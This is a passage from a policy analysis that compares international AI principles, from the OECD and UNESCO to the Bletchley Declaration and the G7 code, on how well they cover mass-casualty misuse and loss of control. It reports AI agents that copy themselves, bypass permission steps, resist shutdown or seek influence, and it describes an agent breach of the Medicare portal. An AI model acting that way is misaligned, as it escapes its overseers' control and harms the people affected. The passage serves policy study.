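- Under principle (b), people must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines".
- Under principle (f), a state that develops or acquires such weapons should consider safeguards against hacking, "the risk of acquisition by terrorist groups and the risk of proliferation".
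- Under principle (g), risk assessment and mitigation should be part of the design, development, testing and deployment of emerging technologies in any weapons system.

Principle (f) is more explicit about dangerous users than anything in the OECD's 2019 text. Governments had agreed on the principle's substance by the end of 2018, while the OECD's experts were still at work. This partly supports the view that the OECD's economic mandate explains its silence, because arms control officials were writing about terrorists at about the same time as digital economy officials were writing about trust and adoption.

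The principle would not help much with the dangers that worried governments at Bletchley, though. It applies to weapons systems, not to a chatbot that explains how to grow a pathogen, and states need only "consider" the risk. Article 36 points out that the same paragraph could apply to any weapon, and objects to singling out terrorist groups when every party to a conflict can commit crimes of terror.

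The responsibility required by principle (b) does not amount to control either, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that nobody can recall. Article 36 similarly argues that commanders can be formally accountable for a system they could not reasonably have controlled because their institution gave it too much freedom to act. The principle that the parties added in 2019 calls for "human-machine interaction" that keeps the use of weapons lawful, but Article 36 finds that it gives little guidance on what that interaction should be.

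Governments have not yet turned the list into anything firmer. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the negotiators' working draft from December, contains provisional wording for an instrument whose legal nature is undecided, and includes the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

### The EU expert group

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) came closer to describing loss of control than any group of governments did in these years. Its *Draft Ethics Guidelines* of December 2018 include a short passage on "potential longer-term concerns". One example is an AGI that improves itself without supervision by building a more powerful successor, which then does the same. The experts warned in a footnote that such a system might "lose alignment with human values, even if its designers carefully implemented them", because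 nothing in such a complex process would guarantee that the original goals survived.

The experts also thought that something so remote deserved attention because, although its probability might be very low, the harm could be very high. They concluded that it was worth spending money to reduce the uncertainty. The OECD presented the same facts about AGI in its companion report but did not draw that conclusion.

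But the group introduced the passage with a notice that the topic had been "highly controversial" among members, who had not agreed on how far these areas raised concerns. It asked the public for views, and the consultation closed on 1 February 2019 with more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018).

The final guidelines appeared in April 2019. They rest on four ethical principles and seven requirements, the first of which is human agency and oversight (European Audiovisual Observatory, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). The group softened the passage on long-term concerns and removed the warning about lost alignment. It called for regular assessment of such concerns but mentioned AGI only in a footnote, adding that many people considered the idea unrealistic.

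The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the EU expert group, wrote in *Der Tagesspiegel* that the group had assigned him to draft "red lines", including one on AI that people can no longer understand and control. He said that members from industry, among others, then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". Haggstrom (2019), a Swedish mathematician who worked with Metzinger on text for the guidelines, reports that their contributions were left out of the final version and shares his disappointment. Both men lost the argument, so they give one side of the story. But if Metzinger's account is right, the EU experts received an explicit proposal about loss of control and chose not to adopt it as a prohibition.

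The final guidelines still went further than the OECD's 2019 text in one practical respect. They came with a list of questions for developers, including whether there is a stop button or some other procedure for safely aborting an operation. The OECD text has nothing so concrete. Organisations tested the list until December 2019, and the group presented a final version in July 2020, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. However, the list is a voluntary checklist written by experts, and no government agreed to it.

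### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO also began with a group of experts, which its director-general set up in March 2020. By mid-May the group had finished the *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020). The draft called for continuous support for research into the safety and security risks of different ways to achieve "long-term AI", in order "to avoid catastrophic harms". It did not define the term, which presumably meant systems well beyond those of the day.

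The experts removed the phrase themselves, before governments had started bargaining over the text. UNESCO's *AI Ethics Draft Recommendation* (2020), which they completed that September, still asked for safety research but no longer connected it with the long term or with catastrophe. UNESCO had held a public consultation in between, so the experts may have been responding to comments. They may also have been trying to make the text easier for governments to accept.

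UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) records about 300 participants from 102 member states and 49 observers at the negotiations on its AI ethics recommendation in April and June 2021. The United States, where most of the leading AI laboratories are, was an observer because it was not then a UNESCO member. The General Conference adopted the text that November, and UNESCO published it as the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

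While the language about catastrophe disappeared, the language about grave decisions became stronger:

| Subject | First version, May 2020 | Experts' draft, September 2020 | Adopted text, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Risks of "long-term AI", "to avoid catastrophic harms" | Risks "of AI technologies" | Risks "of AI technologies" |
| Life-and-death decisions | Not in the principle on proportionality | "final human determination should apply" | The same, and "as a rule" nobody should cede them to AI |
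| Irreversible decisions | Not in the principle on proportionality | Not in the principle on proportionality | "final human determination should apply" |
| Giving up control | People may "share control" with AI, by their own decision | People may "cede control in limited contexts", by their own decision | The same |

The wording on irreversible decisions appeared only after the text had gone to governments. At UNESCO, governments seem to have been willing to go further than the experts on at least one aspect of extreme harm. Blaming the vagueness of texts from this period on diplomats who weakened experts' drafts would therefore be too simple.

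### Decisions made with AI, or control of the AI itself?

Paragraph 26 of UNESCO's Recommendation calls for a person to make the final decision when the outcome could be irreversible or a matter of life and death. If a hospital used software to allocate its last intensive-care beds, for example, a doctor should make the final choice. This is a stronger safeguard than the OECD's "capacity for human determination", which calls only for a person to be able to decide.

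The paragraph is much less useful for an AI agent that copies itself from a company's servers to outside machines. It applies when "decisions are understood to have an impact" that is irreversible or nearly so. A developer who has not foreseen the copying does not know there is a decision to make, and the agent does not ask for approval.

A careful developer could still learn from the paragraph that an agent should not be able to take irreversible steps, such as deleting a database or sending files to an unknown server, without a person's consent. That rule would prevent some cases of loss of control, but only if the agent cannot bypass the permission step. The principle does not require anyone to check this, or to have a way of shutting down an agent that bypasses the step.

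Paragraph 36 discusses control that people give up deliberately. They may "cede control in limited contexts" for the sake of efficacy, and the decision to do so "remains that of humans". Presumably they can also take it back, which makes this different from loss of control, where people never chose to give it up. The paragraph also rules out AI as a replacement for "ultimate human responsibility and accountability", which establishes who is to blame after a disaster but does little to prevent one.

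Human determination does not help against mass-casualty misuse, because a terrorist who follows a model's advice on making a pathogen is a human making the final decision. The useful provision here is paragraph 55, under which governments should work with researchers to "investigate, prevent and mitigate any potentially malicious uses of AI systems". It meets all three conditions for covering the risk: malicious use includes mass murder, governments are responsible for acting, and prevention comes before the harm. It is also clearer than the OECD's "foreseeable use or misuse", because "malicious" cannot be read as meaning ordinary product misuse, such as standing on a chair. However, this wording is only half a sentence in a paragraph mostly about investigating and redressing harm that has already happened.

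UNESCO's general safety clauses are stricter than principle 1.4(a). Where harm to people is possible, paragraph 25 calls for a risk assessment and for measures to "preclude the occurrence of such harm". It does not limit this to "unreasonable" risk. Read literally, the clause would rule out self-driving cars and much medical software, so in practice developers would probably still apply some test of what is reasonable.

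The members were also more open than the OECD to not using AI. They wanted to give societies a basis "to accept or reject AI technologies", and in paragraph 57 they asked public authorities to assess whether adopting AI is appropriate. The OECD's six steps for managing risk do not include this assessment. Paragraph 64 calls for international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety", which outsiders could have checked.

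UNESCO's text therefore covers misuse better than the 2019 Principles. Much like the Principles, it treats loss of control as a harm to avoid under a general heading, but it gives somewhat more support to a developer or government that wants to reject an AI system. Like the OECD's text, it is soft law. In the adopted version, the General Conference recommends that states apply it "on a voluntary basis", a phrase that was not in the experts' first version.

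### Two texts that governments did not negotiate

The Asilomar AI Principles explicitly addressed catastrophic risk as early as 2017. Participants at a Future of Life Institute conference in Asilomar, California, drew up the 23 principles in January of that year. One principle calls for planning for and mitigating catastrophic or existential risks from AI in proportion to their expected impact. Another calls for strict safety and control measures on systems that can improve or copy themselves rapidly. A third states that the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, should serve all of humanity.

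The Beijing AI Principles came out in May 2019, within days of the OECD's. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence issued them together with universities and companies, and China's science ministry backed them. They encourage continuous research into the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence. About two weeks later, China supported the G20 Principles, which use neither term. The Chinese government was evidently comfortable with such language in a domestic document, so the language's absence from the G20 text need not reflect any objection from China.

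The Asilomar and Beijing principles are short, at 646 and 766 words, compared with 3,249 for the OECD Recommendation, according to a survey of AI ethics guidelines that the philosopher Thilo Hagendorff published in 2019. Other groups knew of the Asilomar principles. The EU experts built their draft on an earlier project, AI4People, which had reviewed the Asilomar list and several others and condensed them into five principles: do good, do no harm, preserve human agency, be fair, and operate transparently. Existential risk fits under "do no harm", but the five principles don't mention it, and condensing a list in this way can remove such wording even if nobody opposes it.

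It was easier to be frank at Asilomar than at the OECD, because people who disagreed could decline to sign. Signing also committed people to little, since the principle on catastrophic risk does not identify who should do the planning. The principle therefore describes the danger more clearly than the OECD's 2019 Principles but fails the condition that an identifiable party should act. An OECD text that used Asilomar's wording and made the OECD's "AI actors" responsible for the planning would have met all three conditions.

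### What the surveys counted

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 major AI guidelines and reported that none discussed "the danger of a malevolent AGI or existential threats", which Hagendorff called the "most striking" omission. This doesn't necessarily mean that nobody was writing about catastrophe. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in 17 of the 21 guidelines. Hagendorff searched several databases for documents from the previous five years and left out most purely national texts and most company policies. The 2020 journal version covers 22 guidelines.

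That claim is wrong because his sample includes the Asilomar principles. His coding rule does not justify it either. He ignored isolated mentions in long documents but counted them in guidelines so short that they contain nothing else, and Asilomar is one of the shortest in the sample. The sample also includes the Beijing principles and the OpenAI Charter, which is largely about AGI. He dates the EU text to 2018, so he may also have used the draft with the footnote on lost alignment.

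Hagendorff suggested that guidelines left the subject out because computer scientists wrote most of them, and that "real" experts tended to find the idea of strong AI absurd. This explanation does not fit Asilomar either, because its signatories included prominent AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. His observation that guidelines omitted the subject is more accurate for texts that governments adopted. The OECD Recommendation, the only guideline in his sample that a group of governments had negotiated, did leave it out.

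A larger survey is more careful but has less on catastrophe. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 documents with ethical principles for AI, 88% of them released after 2016. Companies had issued 19, government agencies 18, and intergovernmental or supranational organisations 8. The list includes the Charlevoix vision, the Asilomar principles and Japan's draft guidelines, but not the OECD Recommendation or anything from China. No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, and "non-maleficence", or avoiding harm, appeared in 60.

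The category that includes 60 of the 84 documents is very broad. Jobin and her colleagues put safety, security, precaution, prevention and bodily integrity into it, so a company's promise of secure software could count in the same way as Asilomar's warning about existential risks. The figure shows that most of the documents mentioned harm of some kind, but not how many addressed harm on the scale of mass death.

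The AGORA archive's coding of the G20 annex is, by contrast, too narrow. AGORA's editors tagged the text with eight risk factors, including bias and privacy, but with only two harms, discrimination and violations of civil or human rights. The tags, which a second editor has yet to check, leave out physical danger, which is what "unreasonable safety risk" most obviously refers to. A search by harm for texts about loss of life would therefore miss the G20 Principles, even though principle 1.4(a) can be read to cover loss of life.

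## What did the Bletchley Declaration borrow, and what did it add?

Much of the Declaration's general language about AI was already in the 2019 text, sometimes word for word. Its passages on frontier AI came from writings that researchers, AI companies and British officials had produced in the six months before the summit. The governments accepted the danger as those writings described it but adopted very few of the remedies they proposed.

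### The two texts compared

The table sets the Recommendation, as the OECD adopted it in 2019, beside the Declaration, as the UK Government published it.

| Subject | 2019 text | Bletchley Declaration | Borrowed or new |
|---|---|---|---|
| General aim | "human-centric approach to trustworthy AI", "responsible stewardship" | AI should be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" | Borrowed |
| Shared values | Human rights, fairness, transparency, accountability, safety, privacy | The same, plus "appropriate human oversight" | Mostly borrowed |
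| Timing | "throughout their entire lifecycle" | "across the AI lifecycle" | Borrowed |
| Roles | AI actors, "according to their respective roles" | "All actors have a role to play" | Borrowed |
| Innovation | Policy that "preserves economic incentives to innovate" | A "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach | Borrowed |
| Special responsibility | None | "particularly strong responsibility" on frontier developers | New |
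| Systems of concern | All AI systems | Frontier AI, defined by capability | New |
| Misuse | "foreseeable use or misuse" | "potential intentional misuse" | Sharpened |
| Loss of control | No mention | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | New |
| Fields of concern | Privacy, digital security, safety and bias | Cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation | Partly new |
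| Scale of harm | "unreasonable safety risk" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | New |
| Limits of knowledge | Effects of future uses "may be hard to foresee" | Capabilities "are not fully understood" | Sharpened |
| Testing | A phase of the lifecycle | Part of frontier developers' responsibility | New as a duty |
| Research | Investment in trustworthy AI | An international network on frontier AI safety | New |
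| Records and risk management | Traceability, and systematic risk management in each phase | Openness about plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate" harmful capabilities | Weaker |

Some of the wording matches exactly. "Transparency and explainability" is the heading of the third of the OECD's 2019 principles, and "privacy and data protection" appears in the second. This doesn't prove that the drafters worked from the OECD's text, because UNESCO and the EU's experts used much the same vocabulary, and the governments at Bletchley welcomed earlier international work without naming the OECD or anyone else.

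Before the summit, the UK government explained why it did not plan to develop the older themes. Its paper on the summit's scope, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), said that existing international processes were the best place to deal with misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation. It listed the OECD and the Council of Europe among the bodies already at work, and said the summit should be "complementary and not duplicative". The older vocabulary in the Declaration's opening paragraphs therefore mostly refers to subjects that the host government was content to leave to others.

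Unlike the 2019 text, the Declaration does not mention the rule of law, democratic values, a fair transition for workers or a person's ability to challenge an AI system's result. China's presence at Bletchley may not explain the omission of democratic values, since China had accepted that phrase in the G20 Principles four years earlier.

### What the new wording can do

Principle 1.4(c) makes a developer's duty depend partly on context, which is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. At Bletchley the governments looked at capability instead, so a model can count as frontier even if its only customer so far uses it for a low-risk task such as choosing restaurants. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) had argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* for looking at capability as well as setting. They noted that many governance efforts concentrate on risky uses, even though a model with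 sufficiently dangerous capabilities could do harm in a setting that seems safe.

The "particularly strong responsibility" helps keep companies from shifting responsibility to each other. In the earlier example, where one company trains a biology model and another offers it through an app, the app company still has a role under the Declaration, but the developer has the heavier responsibility and cannot leave safety testing to its customer.

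The Declaration's phrase "intentional misuse" clearly includes crime, whereas a developer could cite product-safety practice to argue that "foreseeable misuse" means only honest mistakes by lawful users. The mention of biotechnology similarly clarifies the scope, since the OECD's definition of digital security did not obviously cover biological weapons.

For loss of control, the important word is "alignment". The governments used it to name the gap between what people intend and what a system pursues as a source of risk. The 2019 text had no term for this gap. Although the Declaration calls problems of control "unintended", it also covers a person who deliberately tells a system to escape control, because that is intentional misuse.

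The admission of ignorance may be the most useful addition. Much of principle 1.4(a) depends on what is foreseeable, and a developer could plead that it had not foreseen what its model would do. In 2023, 28 governments acknowledged that frontier capabilities are "hard to predict", which makes it much harder to excuse a developer that didn't investigate what its model could do. The OECD Council had made a similar admission in 2019 about future applications, but it went on to discuss trust and public debate. The governments at Bletchley concluded that understanding the risks was "especially urgent", and they backed a research network to supply "the best science available for policy making". That research could reduce their dependence on developers' own estimates of how dangerous a model is.

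The Bletchley Declaration also made safety testing and evaluations part of a frontier developer's responsibilities, whereas the 2019 text treated testing only as a phase of the lifecycle. But *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the summit, described safety testing of frontier models as "ad-hoc", with no established standards.

### Where the term "frontier AI" came from

In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes loosely defined frontier models as those close to or above the average capability of the best existing models. The models also had to differ from others in scale, design or mix of abilities. The definition included capability because more capable models have more ways to cause harm, and novelty because researchers understand novel models less well.

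Two months later, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models by danger rather than rank. They applied the term to highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. Their examples included letting a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons, and evading human control through deception. They did not think any model then in use had reached that point, and they admitted that the definition was too imprecise for regulators. As a first approximation, they suggested measuring the computing power used in training, as California, New York and the EU later did.

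Later in July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, the companies defined frontier models as ones that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this definition excludes every model already on the market. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that shielded existing models from regulation. Other critics suspected that the term was intended to shield them.

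British officials acknowledged in the scope paper that they were building on definitions from civil society and companies. They kept much of the companies' wording but wrote "match or exceed", so their definition covers the best current models. They also included some narrow systems, which Anderljung and colleagues had left out because they thought more targeted rules would suit such systems better. The example in the UK government's discussion paper is an AI model for bioengineering, so the specialised biology models that mostly lack safeguards could count as frontier AI if they are capable enough.

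Strait's complaint about a moving target still has some force. The governments compared models with "today's most advanced", and it is unclear whether "today" means November 2023 or the present. If it means November 2023, many models now qualify, including ones that anybody can download. If it means the present, an older model drops out of the class as soon as better ones appear, although it is just as useful to a terrorist as before. The fixed date makes more sense for safety, but then the term no longer applies to only a handful of leading developers.

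OECD staff had heard from some of the experts behind these definitions a year before the summit. Jack Clark, Jade Leung and Joslyn Barnhart, who each co-wrote at least one of the two 2023 papers, all attended the OECD's closed workshop in October 2022. Bletchley was different because a government made the papers' subject the main business of a meeting of states.

### Why misuse and loss of control appear together

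The Declaration pairs deliberate misuse with unintended problems of control, closely following Shevlane and colleagues, who wrote of extreme risks from "misuse or misalignment". They reasoned that developers could unintentionally train a model with dangerous skills, such as hacking or weapons design. A person might then use those skills to cause harm, or the model might apply them harmfully because its training had not given it the aims its developers wanted.

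"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed two kinds of evaluation. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations test whether it tends to use its abilities that way, for example by resisting shutdown or pursuing goals that nobody gave it. The paper also proposed a cautious rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if it were misused or misaligned, even without proof that either will happen.

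The pair began, then, as the scope of a testing method. Shevlane and colleagues left out two other kinds of risk, which they called important: risks that depend heavily on wider social and economic forces, and risks from models that do important jobs incompetently. They thought new evaluations would reveal less about the first, and that existing tests of accuracy already suited the second. These were sensible limits for a paper about evaluations. They are less obviously right for an international declaration. A model that blacks out a power grid through sheer incompetence is neither a case of intentional misuse nor clearly one of alignment, and the old phrase "function appropriately" in principle 1.4(a) covers it better. (The Declaration's warning about catastrophic harm does include harm that is "unintentional", which helps a little.)

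The UK government made the same two categories the focus of the summit. Its example of misuse was a bad actor getting help from AI with a biological or cyber attack. It said loss of control could arise from advanced systems that people would want to share their values and follow their intentions. The discussion paper then split loss of control into two scenarios. In the first, people might hand over more and more decisions to AI systems because doing so is cheaper or more competitive, until they find it very hard to take control back. In the second, AI systems might actively work to gain influence, which would require both a disposition to do so and the ability to overcome people's countermeasures.

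The officials were careful about how likely any of this was, and called catastrophic loss of control "hypothetical and hotly disputed". They wrote that many experts considered the likelihood very low, while many others thought loss of control could be "permanent and catastrophic". They also said the "overarching risk" was a loss of trust that would deny people the technology's benefits. The OECD had the same worry in 2019. A government can evidently have this worry and still discuss catastrophe, which weakens the idea that the worry kept catastrophe out of the 2019 text.

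### From the October draft to the final text

Two weeks before the summit, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quoted from a draft of the declaration, dated 16 October, that the UK had circulated. British officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. The draft was blunter than the text governments accepted.

| Draft of 16 October | Final text |
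|---|---|
| AI "must be" human-centric, safe, trustworthy and responsible | AI "should be" all of these |
| Catastrophic harm from the "most dangerous capabilities" | Catastrophic harm from the "most significant capabilities" |
| Misuse and control are the source of "the most significant" frontier risks | "Substantial risks may arise" from them |
| AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
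| "potentially dangerous frontier AI capabilities" | Systems that are "potentially harmful" |

The negotiators seem to have removed the word "dangerous" throughout the draft, and it does not appear in the final version. The UK Government's press release that day still described the systems as "potentially dangerous", which was closer to the draft than to what the countries had agreed. Surprisingly, "catastrophic" stayed in, although many milder words were removed.

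The most interesting change is to the sentence about control. The draft described one mechanism, AI that seeks power, in nearly the same words as the UK's discussion paper. Sceptics of that mechanism could more easily accept the final wording. The final wording is a weaker warning but covers more, because "issues of control relating to alignment" also describes people gradually handing decisions to systems that do not do quite what they want.

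Public accounts of the negotiation do not show who asked for which change. Computing's *Government trying to formalise AI risks before November summit* reports that the prime minister's advisers travelled to China, the EU and the United States to seek agreement. According to Milligan and Deutsch, the European Commission wanted a process for international collaboration and an approach consistent with its own AI legislation, including on cyber misuse and loss of control.

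Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, said in a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, that he had expected the talks in Beijing to be difficult but found himself "pushing on an open door". People there wanted to discuss risks "extremely similar" to those in Western debates about AI safety. Researchers at the Beijing Academy of AI, which had issued principles mentioning superintelligence in 2019, talked to him about self-replicating AI systems and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Clifford did not know how far these ideas had spread from the West, but his account suggests that China did not need much persuading that the subject belonged in an international text.

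Clifford also thought the timing had helped, because in late 2023 China felt behind in AI, partly due to American export controls on chips, and so had reason to talk. He doubted that the countries could have agreed even this much six months later. Clifford had a stake in the summit's reputation, but he was there, and he was modest about the result.

### What the governments left out

The governments did not define "catastrophic", although definitions were available, so each reader of the Declaration has to decide what it covers. Shevlane and colleagues had given tens of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as examples of an extreme risk. Anthropic published a policy that September with a lower figure. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, the company would count thousands of deaths, for example, as catastrophic if a model directly caused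 them and they would not have happened without it. California later set its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An attack that killed 5,000 people would thus be catastrophic by Anthropic's and California's standards but fall short of the death toll that Shevlane and colleagues gave.

The governments that signed the Declaration also set no threshold for when a model is too risky to train or release. This is where the Declaration differs most from its sources. Anderljung and colleagues thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, so they wanted registration and reporting requirements, outside scrutiny of models, and a regulator that could punish violations or perhaps license frontier models. Shevlane and colleagues wrote that developers should delay or pause training if test results are worrying. The governments included testing in the Declaration but didn't specify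 consequences for failing a test, and they only "encourage" developers to be open about their plans.

The declaration doesn't mention extinction either. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had argued publicly before the summit that AI could threaten the human species, and Fortune (2023) reported that some Chinese academics at the meeting signed a stricter statement about existential risk. The omission makes little difference to which risks the declaration covers, since an event that killed everyone would certainly be catastrophic. It matters more for how much precaution people think is reasonable, because a government that takes extinction seriously has grounds to give up much more for safety than one that imagines a very bad cyberattack.

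The Declaration also leaves out military use. The scope paper had limited the focus on misuse to "non-state actors", which suggests that the host did not want to discuss what armed forces do with AI. The governments dropped that limit in the Declaration, which refers to "intentional misuse" without specifying by whom. Read literally, the phrase could include a state that uses AI to design a biological weapon, but that reading is unreliable because 28 governments would hardly have accepted a rule about their own armed forces without mentioning them. The omission also affects loss of control. In the discussion paper, the UK government noted that a catastrophe would require AI systems to have some control over high-impact systems, and its examples were military and financial.

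The Declaration also does not fill one of the 2019 text's main gaps on mass-casualty misuse, since it does not mention publishing model weights. Summit participants did discuss the issue. In its roundtable summaries, the UK government (2023) recorded that it is "impossible to withdraw an open access model with dangerous capabilities once released", although participants also wanted an open discussion of the benefits.

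### Did the warning distract from present harms?

ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* reports that Rashik Parmar, who headed BCS, the British professional body for computing, welcomed the Declaration's attention to disinformation because he found it "more pressing than speculation about existential risk". Other critics went further and argued that talk of catastrophe diverts attention from current harms. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* observes that the summit caused controversy by pushing long-term risks to the front of the discussion.

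Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and gave the objection some historical support in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. In the 2000s and 2010s, he wrote, governments warned in good faith of a "Cyber 9/11" that never came, and gave less attention to the flawed software behind industrial-scale data theft. Because effort is finite, exaggerating one threat can leave people exposed to others, even if nobody intends to neglect them.

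Defenders can point out that the Declaration, before turning to frontier AI, names housing, employment, health and justice among the areas where AI already poses significant risks. It also lists fairness, bias and privacy among the issues to address, and affirms that "all of these issues are critically important". Anderljung and colleagues had likewise written that governments should urgently address the risks of current systems, and that rules for frontier AI would be in addition. The two concerns also overlap technically. The UK's discussion paper describes a biased model as a kind of alignment failure, since it behaves in a way its developers did not intend, so better alignment methods might help with both bias and frontier risks.

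The phrase "critically important" is a weak answer by itself, because the governments attached no work to it and the agenda at the end of the Declaration is entirely about frontier risk. A better answer is that other work continued. The G7 agreed a code of conduct for AI developers in the same week, and the EU adopted its AI Act the following year, with many rules for present-day uses such as hiring and credit. It is hard to find a law on bias or privacy that failed because of Bletchley, though a shift in attention would leave little evidence.

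Events have also weakened Martin's comparison with Cyber 9/11. The UK's 2023 discussion paper said that AI agents tended to get stuck in loops and that no system could survive and copy itself on the internet. By 2025, according to *ANCHOR*, researchers had found that 11 of the 32 systems they tested could replicate themselves. The break-ins at Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal followed in 2026. None of this was a catastrophe, but control problems that seemed speculative at Bletchley are now causing harm.

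### Was it too vague?

Fortune found few firm commitments in the Declaration, which it thought was to be expected from a compromise between rivals. Amanda Brock of OpenUK, which represents open-technology businesses, told ITPro that the agreement would need practical details. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge said the test would be whether countries co-operated on "the concrete governance steps that need to follow", such as international standards and monitoring. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Clifford, suggested that it is easy to agree that a new technology is a big deal, and that the hard part comes when governments try to set limits.

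Clifford replied that the vagueness was deliberate. The UK had wanted one truly global layer of agreement and had said from the start that it would be "thin". A thicker layer was for Western countries. Its first product came on the second day, when ten countries and the EU met ten AI companies and issued a joint statement on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the United States, Japan and Singapore among the countries, but not China. Martin judged that statement thin too, although it came from a smaller group.

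Other defenders valued the meeting more than the text. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) considered the relationships formed at the summit arguably as important as its commitments, since many of the ministers, diplomats and executives were meeting for the first time. Martin argued that the realistic alternative was no summit, and recalled that nobody had held such a conversation before the internet spread. The internet's designers had not expected people to use it for serious harm, and the world has been dealing with the consequences since.

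These are good reasons to have held the summit and signed something with China, but they don't show that the wording had to be so loose. A sentence calling on developers to delay a release when tests reveal a grave danger would not have required a treaty, a numerical threshold or inspectors. There is no record that anyone proposed such a sentence, so we don't know whether China, India or the United States would have refused it.

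### Does the Declaration cover the two risks?

The Declaration meets the three conditions for covering a risk better than the 2019 text does, particularly the first. It names intentional misuse and problems of control directly, and singles out biotechnology and cybersecurity, so nobody has to argue about whether "misuse" includes murder or whether an uncontrollable system "functions appropriately".

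The Declaration also meets the condition that an identifiable party should act. It makes developers of frontier AI responsible for the safety of their systems, while governments resolved to identify and understand the risks and "as appropriate act" on them. The duty on developers is firmer than the one governments gave themselves. On timing, safety applies across the lifecycle, and the governments wanted developers' plans "to prevent misuse and issues of control", which requires action before harm occurs.

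So the Declaration covers both mass-casualty misuse and loss of control. But the conditions are easy to meet, and the Declaration is less specific than Japan's 2017 draft guidelines about what developers should do about loss of control. The Japanese draft asks developers to consider human supervision, shutdown and disconnection from the network. The Declaration mentions "appropriate human oversight" once, in its general list of issues, and doesn't mention shutdown. A developer could test a model thoroughly and publish a good plan, but still have no way to stop a copy that had escaped.

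The Declaration fits the Medicare portal breach more easily than principle 1.4(a) does, because OpenAI's internal agent was frontier AI by any reading, it acted against its developer's wishes, and the harm was to cybersecurity. The Declaration would have supported testing how the agent behaved when a website refused it access. It would not have shortened the twelve weeks OpenAI took to tell the Australian agency, because the governments had encouraged companies to be transparent about their plans for dealing with harmful capabilities but had not asked them to report what went wrong.

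## Have later revisions and declarations closed the gap?

Later revisions and declarations have closed part of the gap. In 2024 the OECD added a clause on overriding and shutting down AI systems, citing the Bletchley talks about loss of control as a reason. The G7 has asked developers to test whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon. But neither the revised OECD Recommendation nor the G7's code contains the word "catastrophic", and neither sets a threshold at which a developer should stop. Governments sharpened the Bletchley warning at their next summit, in Seoul, and then largely moved on to other subjects until the autumn of 2026.

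### The G7's Hiroshima code

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, G7 leaders (2023) welcomed guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that build advanced AI, work they had launched that May under Japan's presidency. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* consists of eleven voluntary actions intended to "build on the existing OECD AI Principles".

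Much of the code is familiar from the 2019 text. Developers should manage risks across the lifecycle so that systems "do not pose unreasonable risks", and should keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable. The main addition is a list of dangers that developers should consider when they design their tests. It includes:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as systems that make it easier for "non-state actors" to develop or use weapons
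- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities
- the capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city"

The G7 code's item on weapons covers mass-casualty misuse more plainly than the Bletchley Declaration does, because it describes what could go wrong in biotechnology, which the declaration only mentions as a field of concern. The code also meets the other two conditions for covering a risk, because it addresses developers and calls for testing before deployment.

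The code covers loss of control less thoroughly. The item on models that copy themselves is useful because such models may be hard to stop. But people can also lose control of a system that never copies itself, and the code does not mention alignment, resistance to correction or shutdown. The item on chain reactions comes closest to describing a catastrophe, but it considers effects only up to the scale of a city, which is an odd limit for a list that begins with biological weapons.

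In the introduction to the code, the G7 states that organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that "facilitate terrorism" or pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", which it calls "not acceptable". This is close to a prohibition, although developers still decide for themselves whether a risk is substantial. It is firmer than anything at Bletchley, where governments did not tell developers not to build anything.

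The G7 also wanted developers to store model weights securely, partly to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release". Secure storage protects against thieves and careless employees, but not against a company choosing to publish a dangerous model.

The G7 asked developers to share information about safety risks and dangerous capabilities with each other and, "as appropriate", with public authorities. OpenAI was slow to report the Medicare portal breach, which fits badly with that request, but the G7 set no deadline for reporting.

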